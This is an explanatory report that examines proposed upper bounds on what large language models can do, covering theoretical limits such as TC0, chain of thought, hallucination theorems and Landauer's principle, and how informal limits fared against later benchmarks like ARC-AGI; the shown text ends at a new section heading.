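# Upper bounds on what large language models can do and how far they will change society

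## What would an upper bound on a language model be?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot built on LLMs, in November 2022, people have argued over what LLMs will never do and how much they can at most change work, education or crime. Such claims set upper bounds. An upper bound is a level that a capability or an effect will not exceed, under stated conditions and by a stated date. "Capability" here means what a model can do under the best use anyone can make of it, which may be much more than it did on one occasion.

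People plan around such claims even when nobody has written them down. A university that sets take-home essays relies on some belief about how well chatbots write, and a company that trains junior programmers for work five years off relies on one about how well chatbots will program by then. Being wrong about the technology's limits could do either of them serious harm.

### How developers make a chatbot and extend it

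A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. During the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the error less likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, says that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Over enough examples, the weights come to encode some chemistry, because this helps the network predict text such as the last line of a worked chemistry problem.

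Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good responses and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can depend on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on whether an answer passes an automatic check. In the essay *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025), a computer scientist who works on language models, explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to produce its R1 model. DeepSeek took an earlier model, gave it hard problems, and trained it to do more of what it had done when it answered correctly.

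A model can gain further abilities after training from the way people run it. For example, it can write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer that gives it more computation per problem. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. When a model wrote a chain of thought first, it compared how well a pencil, coffee beans and a candle fit the clues, and correctly chose the coffee bean.

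Developers also attach tools. In October 2024 OpenAI began offering web search to ChatGPT's paying users, Fortune (2024) reported. Developers can also add a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model then works as an agent, which plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and carries on. Developers can add a search engine or a scaffold without changing the model's weights. The same model may therefore do more in its second year on the market than in its first, and tests run on the day of release may have underestimated its capability.

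### One model, the whole approach, or the effect on society

"AI can't do that" may be a claim about a current model, about all future models built with the same approach, or about how far the technology will change society. People often treat evidence for the first claim as if it settled the other two.

At the start of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a human programmer just under ten minutes. A year later the figure was about half an hour. The ten-minute figure was a fair description of the agents of early 2025, but it was not an upper bound on what LLM agents could ever do. The same review lists things that most experts agreed, in February 2026, AI could not do, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. Bengio and colleagues offer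 the list as a summary of current systems, and it supports no conclusion about the systems of the following winter.

It is also unclear what counts as "the same approach." Someone who said in 2021 that pure text prediction would never produce a good mathematician might still be right, because developers have since added reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Carlini points out that physics ruled out a computer with a million vacuum tubes per square inch, and that this bound held but stopped mattering once engineers had transistors. A true bound on one method is little help in predicting what computers or AI will do if engineers can replace that method.

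A language model's effect on society depends on how good its work has to be for the purpose, on its price, and on how many people bother to use it. Student essays are the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues note that even systems that excel at complex tasks may invent citations and facts, but they also report that widespread use by students poses significant challenges to the integrity and validity of academic assessment. These findings are compatible because an essay can contain errors and still pass. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the low-cost version of its GPT-5.6 model, by 80 percent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The cut did not make Luna more capable, but it made many more uses worth paying for, so a model could keep spreading for years even if it never improved again.

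AI tools that score well on programming tests can still reduce programmers' output. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, even though the programmers believed it was making them more productive. So neither a model's level of capability nor a ceiling on it determines how large its effect will be.

### What a usable bound needs

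An upper bound has to name a task, the conditions of use, a date and a reason before anyone can rely on it or find out later that it was wrong. The February 2026 entry on multi-day projects leaves the task and the conditions vague. A project could be a new operating system or a small firm's tax return. The conditions could include a web browser, a team of agents and a large budget for computation, or none of these. Bengio and colleagues do supply a date, since they refer only to current systems. Elsewhere in the review they give part of the reason, which is that agents lose track of their progress on long tasks and cope badly with the unexpected. Even a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail the whole job.

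A fuller version, with invented numbers, might be: "No LLM on public sale before the end of 2028, given a browser, a code editor and $1,000 of computation per attempt, will complete more than half of a published set of software projects that each take a skilled engineer a month." This claim is better for being falsifiable, but it is only a guess without a reason to support it.

The reason for a bound shows how far it extends and what would undo it. Carlini, who argues for wide error bars on the future of LLMs, contrasts LLMs with attempts to reach the moon by tower or hot-air balloon. A taller tower gets closer and a balloon gets closer still, but known physical laws explain why no tower or balloon will ever get there. Carlini finds no such law behind the limits people propose for LLMs. If a bound instead has a practical reason, such as agents losing their place in long tasks, it lasts only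 until somebody builds an agent that keeps its place.

### "It failed" and "it cannot"

Carlini separates "can not" from "currently do not", but much public argument about chatbots confuses the two. In two well-known examples, one model failed to count the letter r in "strawberry" and another answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.7. Each failure shows only that a particular model, with particular wording and settings, got a question wrong. To show that language models cannot count letters, one would have to rule out success with different wording, a longer chain of thought, further training, or a tool (a single line of code counts letters correctly), as well as success by future models.

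The settings alone can make a large difference to how well a model performs. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results for a model named s1, which did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when the experimenters let it compute for longer before answering. A tester who tried only the shortest setting would have recorded failures on questions the model could answer with more time. Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given task, because performance also depends heavily on the particular examples and prompts. Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation, and testers can seldom be sure that more of it would not have improved the result.

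If a model solves a problem under fair conditions, it can solve that problem at least sometimes, and later failures don't change that. The result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be higher. Even a lower bound can be wrong if the model saw the test questions during training and reproduced the answers from memory, which researchers call data contamination. Tests that have been checked for this are much better at showing what a model can do than what it can't.

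### Some terms from testing and forecasting

Most published tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Each benchmark has a maximum score, and sooner or later the leading models get close to it. For example, they score over 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another. Saturation doesn't show whether the models have reached the limit of their ability, just as a bathroom scale that stops at 100 kilograms can't show whether someone weighs more.

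A group's median forecast is the middle one, with half of the forecasts above it and half below. A single forecaster's median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Neither works well as an upper bound, because a forecaster whose medians are right should still expect outcomes to exceed them half the time.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, so its upper end is not a ceiling. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval of 40 to 85 for the best score on some benchmark at the end of next year. That leaves a 10% chance that the score falls outside the range. If that chance splits evenly between the two ends, about five in a hundred such forecasts should have outcomes above the range, even if the forecaster does everything right. This may be tolerable for a benchmark score, but when the question is about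 a dangerous capability, those five cases could be the ones that matter most.

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate probability forecasts. They earned that record mostly on geopolitical questions, so it does not by itself show that they will forecast AI equally well.

### What early deployment has covered

The public has used LLMs widely for about four years, and the product changed a great deal during that time. Fortune reports that 250 million people used ChatGPT each week by October 2024. BNN Bloomberg reports 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and says that at the end of July OpenAI announced more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* reports a similar outside estimate from June 2026, by the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower. OpenAI's *DevDay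 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives the latest figure, 1.2 billion weekly users.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Sensor Tower counted monthly users of an app, whereas OpenAI's July total also included users of Codex, its product for programmers, and ChatGPT Work, which connects to other applications. Use is also uneven across the world. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

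OpenAI introduced agents that can "take on ongoing responsibilities" only at the September event. On 2 December 2026 it extended one kind, called dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Companies on its Enterprise plan get them by default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The 1.2 billion figure covers everyone who uses OpenAI's products, many of whom may never have given an agent a task. So there is a fairly long record of how people use chatbots that answer questions, but only a very short one for agents that act unprompted. Findings from 2023 about jobs or fraud concern a product quite different from the one on sale in December 2026.

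People draw upper bounds from four sources: experience of using the models, theory, tests of existing models, and trends. Experience is probably the most common source for bounds on the effect on society. Theory means mathematical or physical arguments about what a machine of this kind could ever compute. To draw a bound from a trend, people extend a curve, such as a scaling law (a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training computation), and look for the point where it flattens.

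## Does mathematics or physics limit what language models can do?

Theory looks like the best of these sources because a theorem stays true and no engineer has yet found a way around the laws of thermodynamics, whereas a test result may go out of date with the next release. But a theorem applies to a mathematical object with exactly stated properties. To derive a limit on ChatGPT from a theorem, somebody also has to show that ChatGPT has those properties, and most formal arguments about LLMs are weak on this point.

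*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts the published arguments by the kind of limit they rely on. Some critics hold that no computer could do what a mind does. Others accept that a computer could do it in principle, but think it would take far too long, that no machine could learn it from data, or that language models in particular can't represent the solution. Refuting one of these claims may not refute the others.

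### A fixed amount of computation per token

Essentially all LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position in the text draw on information from other positions. A layer can process all the positions at the same time, which makes transformers efficient to train on thousands of chips. The model outputs one token after the last layer, so a model with 100 layers does 100 layers of computation before that token, whether the question is the capital of France or the solution to a large system of equations.

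In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and checks the count against a set number. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³.

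Suppose an office has a vast number of clerks who all work at once but must finish every job in ten rounds of memos. They could count the votes in a national election. They would probably struggle to follow a trail of fifty sealed letters, each naming the desk where the next one lies, because nobody can find a letter until somebody has read the one before it.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve, if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This is because a shallow circuit can do the arithmetic of one layer, and a fixed stack of shallow circuits is still shallow. If standard conjectures hold, a transformer of this kind can't exactly solve every system of linear equations, or decide for every logical formula whether some choice of values makes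 it true.

The conjectures matter because nobody had shown that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August 2026 survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, lists the question as open. The theorem also applies only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might still solve every small case that anyone cares about.

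Even with those conditions, the weakness could have seriously limited the whole approach. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design parallel enough to train at massive scale would share it. But they noted that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, which chatbots do whenever they write more than one token.

### What the chain of thought adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how many it may write as the input grows. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. If it can grow as any polynomial in the length,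 transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

In the proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token in the chain of thought records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it must work out which symbol the head would now be reading. It adds up the earlier moves to find the head's position, then finds the last time the head was there and retrieves the symbol written at that step. The text serves as memory, and each new token allows another pass through all the layers.

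The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard layer design. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result showing that the form of attention real models use is enough to simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related theorem and ran experiments. In one task, a small transformer had to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. It was much more accurate when it wrote down the intermediate arrangements.

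If the conjectures hold, the TC0 theorem limits what a model can do when it has to answer without writing anything down. This is similar to the limit on what people can multiply in their heads, which is a real limit but a poor guide to what an accountant can do with paper.

The remaining limits are mostly on computing resources. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of thought that grows as n² would be a million tokens long, and one that grows as n³ would be a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal think that so many passes through a large model are probably intractable in practice. Real models also have a context window, a maximum length of text that they can take into account at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Tools can get round some of these limits. For example, a model that can run code can solve linear equations by writing a ten-line program and reading the result,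 instead of working through them token by token.

The chain-of-thought theorem also gives optimists only limited support, because it proves that suitable weights exist for each problem in P but not that training will find them.

### Problems that are hard for every computer

A transformer with a polynomially long chain of thought can solve only problems in P, and many useful problems seem to lie outside it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on two theorists' blog, Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most theorists believe P and NP are different, but this was unproved as of 3 December 2026.

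If P and NP are different, no LLM will solve every large case of an NP-hard problem exactly in a reasonable time, and neither will any other computer or any person. This bound therefore doesn't help anyone choose between an LLM and a human expert. It also applies only to the worst cases, and the cases that come up in practice are often much easier.

Arguments from computational hardness can also rest on assumptions that turn out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once, where each condition mentions three of n true-or-false variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs time that grows exponentially with n, and theorists used this to derive many other hardness results, including one for finding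 groups of mutual friends. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The derivations are still valid, but they no longer establish those results because they depend on a false assumption.

The new algorithm changed little in practice. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the solvers people already use. Its advantage is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns performance as problems grow without limit. The TC0 theorem is also asymptotic, so it too is a weak guide to problems of ordinary size.

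AI has also produced new proofs that problems are hard. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than a polynomial number of gates to compute the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) had listed computing the permanent among the tasks beyond a transformer that answers immediately. The new theorem doesn't settle whether the permanent is hard for circuits of threshold gates, which are a different kind of circuit. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, reports in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, then rose to 96% after the November proof.

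### Do small errors make long answers impossible?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a much simpler argument in talks in 2023. An LLM writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of making the answer unacceptable. The probability that an answer of n tokens is acceptable is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

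If e is 0.01, so that 99 tokens in every 100 are fine, then by this argument a 1,000-token answer succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.004%, or one in roughly 23,000. Models do sometimes behave as the argument describes. For example, the model that said "sugar cube" in the riddle about the coffee bean went on to defend its mistake line by line.

The flaw in the formula is that it multiplies probabilities as if errors were independent, with every token equally likely to be wrong whatever has happened so far. Real errors tend to cluster, because some questions are much harder for a model than others. Suppose that a tenth of answers have errors in 10% of their tokens and the rest have none. The average error rate per token is still 1%, but 90% of the answers are flawless.

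The formula also applies only if errors are never corrected. A model that writes a chain of thought can notice a mistake and go back, and an agent can run its program and see that it crashes. If the model catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The chance of producing 1,000 tokens with no uncorrected error then rises from almost zero to about 90% (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), without any change in how the model produces tokens.

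Repairing 99% of errors lets a model produce about a hundred times as many tokens before it reaches the same poor odds, but at 100,000 tokens its chance of success is back to about 0.005%. LeCun's reasoning is therefore partly right, because for longer tasks either the rate of unrepaired errors has to fall or something has to check the work along the way.

Checks along the way help a great deal. Say that an agent splits the 100,000 tokens into 100 stages of 1,000, with a reliable test after each stage and up to three attempts at each. A stage fails only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The whole job then succeeds about 90% of the time. (This calculation assumes independence too, this time between attempts. An agent that has misunderstood the task may well fail all three in the same way, and for many jobs no reliable test exists.)

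In formal mathematics, software can check every step of a proof. Anthropic's proof about the permanent came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, and Lean rejects a proof if even one step is invalid. A system that writes in Lean can read the error message and try again. If (1 − e)ⁿ were a bound on what LLM-based systems can produce, long proofs of this kind would be among their least likely outputs.

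### Must a language model make things up?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Several papers have proved that hallucination is inevitable. The proofs are sound, but what they show depends largely on how each paper defines hallucination.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof lists all the models in some class and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once, and if each model is paired with infinitely many questions in this way, it is wrong on infinitely many. *On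 the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that some queries will always make a model hallucinate, no matter how large or well trained it is.

The proof relies on almost nothing specific to language models, so the same construction works against a search engine, an encyclopedia, or any other system that answers questions by a fixed procedure. It also gives no reason to think that models fail on questions anybody would ask, because it defines the "truth" only to contradict the models' answers.

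Infinitely many errors can still be rare. A system that errs only on powers of ten makes infinitely many errors, but only ten among the numbers up to a billion, or one in a hundred million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which every model fails against the same set of acceptable answers, but takes the view that such errors can be made negligible in practice.

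Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a more practical argument, which predicts a rate of hallucination. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, a model can't work out an obscure person's birthday from their name, so it can only get the birthday from text that states it. If many such facts appear exactly once in the training text, many more probably don't appear at all (statisticians use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed). A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, has to leave some probability for claims it hasn't seen. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so it will sometimes state false ones. Kalai and Vempala show that its hallucination rate on facts of this kind must be close to the share of them that appeared exactly once. If that share is 20%, the rate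 should be about 20%, even when the training text contains no errors.

This bound is real, but it applies to a model that keeps predicting text in a calibrated way, and post-training can change that. Two years later, the same two researchers and two colleagues examined why hallucinations survive post-training (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). They point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Under the definition that Xu and colleagues use, "I don't know" is a wrong answer whenever a right one exists, but for most users it's a good reply and much better than a made-up answer.

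Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations on the way people grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is only 10% sure gains an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank, so it scores best by always guessing. If graders deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and the model would score best by guessing only when it was more than 50% sure. They therefore propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding another hallucination test would do little while those benchmarks still reward guessing.

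Measurements from autumn 2026 suggest that developers have a lot of choice over how often their models guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience and reports a "hallucination rate". This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining to answer. The rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%.

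These rates measure how often a model gives a false answer instead of admitting ignorance, counting only the questions it doesn't get right. A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are false. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, answers six of the other ten wrongly and declines to answer the rest. Its rate is 60%, and it has made six false statements. A model that gets only 20 right, answers eight of the other 80 wrongly and declines the rest has a rate of just 10%, but it has made eight false statements. To know how often a model misleads people, you also need to know how many questions it gets right.

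No theorem here prevents a model from declining to answer. The real limit is on the information available to it. If a fact is missing from its training text and the model can't work it out, the model has to look it up or do without it.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn from data?

The boldest formal claim is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

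Their proof starts with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviours that humans might show in them. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any machine learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible even for Ingenia, it must be infeasible for real engineers with messy data.

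Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem called AI-by-Learning, in which the task is to find a program, no longer than some maximum length, that picks suitable behaviours a little more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, so the program has to beat 1% by some margin. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than polynomially. In their "Ingenia theorem", they class the problem as intractable.

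The proof of the theorem uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given a source of examples, each labeled 0 or 1, and guaranteed that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to find out which. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, you could feed it these examples and test the program it produced. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it didn't, there is none. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently too, which theorists believe is impossible.

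Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes its meaning halfway through the argument. It starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. That includes distributions no human ever produced, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which cryptographers design to be unpredictable. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no efficient method can learn every such distribution. Computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s, and the result doesn't establish whether human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

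Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks were doing so by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured, which could make it easier to learn. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. Algorithms are a possible exception, because people can carry out arbitrary ones, including some whose results nobody could learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper to do this, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps.

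I would add only that the bar in the theorem is very low, but the report's case does not rest on that.

Chatbots already pick acceptable replies far more often than a random choice among all possible replies would, at least in ordinary written exchanges.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable. Human behaviour may still be infeasible to learn, but proving this would require a precise mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has.

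Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, particularly in open-ended environments where the past is a poor sample of the future. Even if they are right, a machine can often do a person's work without modelling the person, as a pocket calculator does arithmetic without imitating a bookkeeper's brain. To derive a limit on language models from this argument, one would have to name a task and show that doing it well requires the kind of model they rule out.

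### What physics allows

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The principle covers any irreversible step, meaning one whose inputs can't be recovered from its output, such as a logic gate that turns two bits into one.

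Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules) for one 16-bit arithmetic operation, which is roughly 50 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. An operation erases more than one bit, but even if it erased a thousand, the chip would still use about 50,000 times the minimum. Moving data takes even more energy. Reading one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching one 16-bit number uses around 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it.

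How far chips are from the limit depends on what counts as an erasure. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives an estimate for an Intel processor of the time, using the extreme, pessimistic assumption that every one of its 4.3 billion transistors erases a bit at each step. On that assumption, the chip was only about a thousand times above the limit. According to the paper, the historical trend, in which efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, would reach the limit within 15 to 60 years.

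Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information, so a reversible computer, whose inputs can always be worked out from its outputs, would avoid it. Physicists know of no fundamental minimum for the energy such a machine would use, though nobody has built one that could run an LLM. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) describes experimental magnetic devices that perform more conventional operations and already work near the limit.

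Landauer's limit bounds how many irreversible operations a computer can perform per joule, but not what a model can do with them, since a better algorithm may need far fewer operations. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently permits human-level ability at that power. Shortages of electricity and chips may slow developers down long before Landauer's limit does, but those shortages are limits of supply rather than physics.

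### Which of these are real bounds?

Landauer's principle sets a real limit on irreversible computing, and Kalai and Vempala's theorem sets one on calibrated text prediction. The TC0 theorem limits transformers that answer without intermediate text, but which tasks it rules out depends on unproved conjectures. The limits on NP problems also depend on a conjecture, and they apply to every computer. Xu and colleagues prove that no model can be right under every conceivable version of the truth, but this has little bearing on how often a model will mislead people.

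LeCun's formula would be a bound only if errors were independent and permanent, but they are neither. The Ingenia theorem limits learning from arbitrary data, and nobody has shown that it applies to human behaviour. None of these results sets an upper limit on how well an LLM with a chain of thought, tools and a way to check its work could write software, teach a class or help someone commit fraud.

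## What became of the limits people proposed?

Most of the limits people have proposed for LLMs were based on informal arguments rather than theorems. Someone noticed that models kept failing at a task, thought the task needed real intelligence, and concluded that LLMs would never do it. Several of these claims are now old enough to check.

### Carlini's mistake and his challenge

Carlini once made a claim of this kind himself. Between about 2018 and 2021 he treated language models as fun toys that might help with a few specific jobs, such as translation, but would never be generally useful. Around 2021 he was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next token could not make it write more than a few coherent paragraphs, or form any internal model of the world. By March 2025, when he published his essay, he found LLMs extremely useful in his own work and wrote that he had been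 wrong. (He was also about to start a job at Anthropic, as he told his readers.)

This experience made him suspicious of limits proposed by other people. Physics explains why no tower or balloon will reach the moon, but he thinks the limits people propose for LLMs are closer to assumptions. He lists four that a sceptic might still believe in March 2025: that LLMs can't generalise from a small amount of data, can't produce anything more intelligent than their training data, can't reason beyond a fixed number of steps, and can't generate new knowledge. He considered the first three already partly wrong. The limit on reasoning steps comes from the limit on computation per token, and a chain of thought largely removes it.

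Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down a specific line now and agree to change their mind if a model crosses it. He also offers to write a paper with any sceptic who can supply a set of problems that people find trivial but that the sceptic thinks no model will solve in the near future. They would publish the problems and wait a year or two. Carlini puts the chance that the models would win at about 70%.

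### The case for a plateau

In the same essay, Carlini argues that progress could stall, and his main example is the US space programme. When NASA began in 1958, it received 0.1% of the federal budget. Its share grew tenfold in three years, then fourfold in the next four. Someone in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected a moon base and people on Mars. NASA's share then halved within about five years and never recovered. Twelve people walked on the moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody had been back when Carlini wrote.

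The moon programme had advanced by brute force, and taxpayers stopped paying for it because the landings made no money. The rockets had not reached a physical limit. Carlini thinks LLMs could lose their funding too. The most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released, was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. If a recession or disappointing products put investors off, progress could stop well short of what the method can achieve.

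So far, spending has kept rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. It rose about ninetyfold in three years, whereas NASA's share of the budget rose fortyfold in seven. Carlini's plateau has not arrived, but the comparison with NASA is still relevant because no company can multiply its spending at this rate for long.

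### Learning from a few examples

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether a machine can learn a new rule from only a few examples. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, one before a change and one after. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that the largest shape takes the colour of the smallest.

OpenAI's o3 model could solve puzzles from the original set by the time of Carlini's essay, though at great expense. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3% on a harder set. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on that harder set, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

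ARC Prize had by then replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. When this version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*). In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but the 100% matters more for an upper bound, because a bound has to hold even under the most favourable conditions.

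These results refute the claim that LLMs can't work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples in the prompt, but they don't show that LLMs learn as efficiently as people. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand, and Carlini accepts that language models need many orders of magnitude more data than a person does to learn the same task.

Carlini's own example of this line was learning a new board game from its rules, and models have a weaker record there. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The future of AI* listed a test in which leading models played the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times. They did not improve with practice and scored far below expert humans. Newer models have done better at a video game, Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games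 at the basic difficulty. Because the game is nearly ten years old, the experimenters also tried its 2026 sequel, which the models knew less about. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with an estimated 95% for top human players.

### Doing better than the training data

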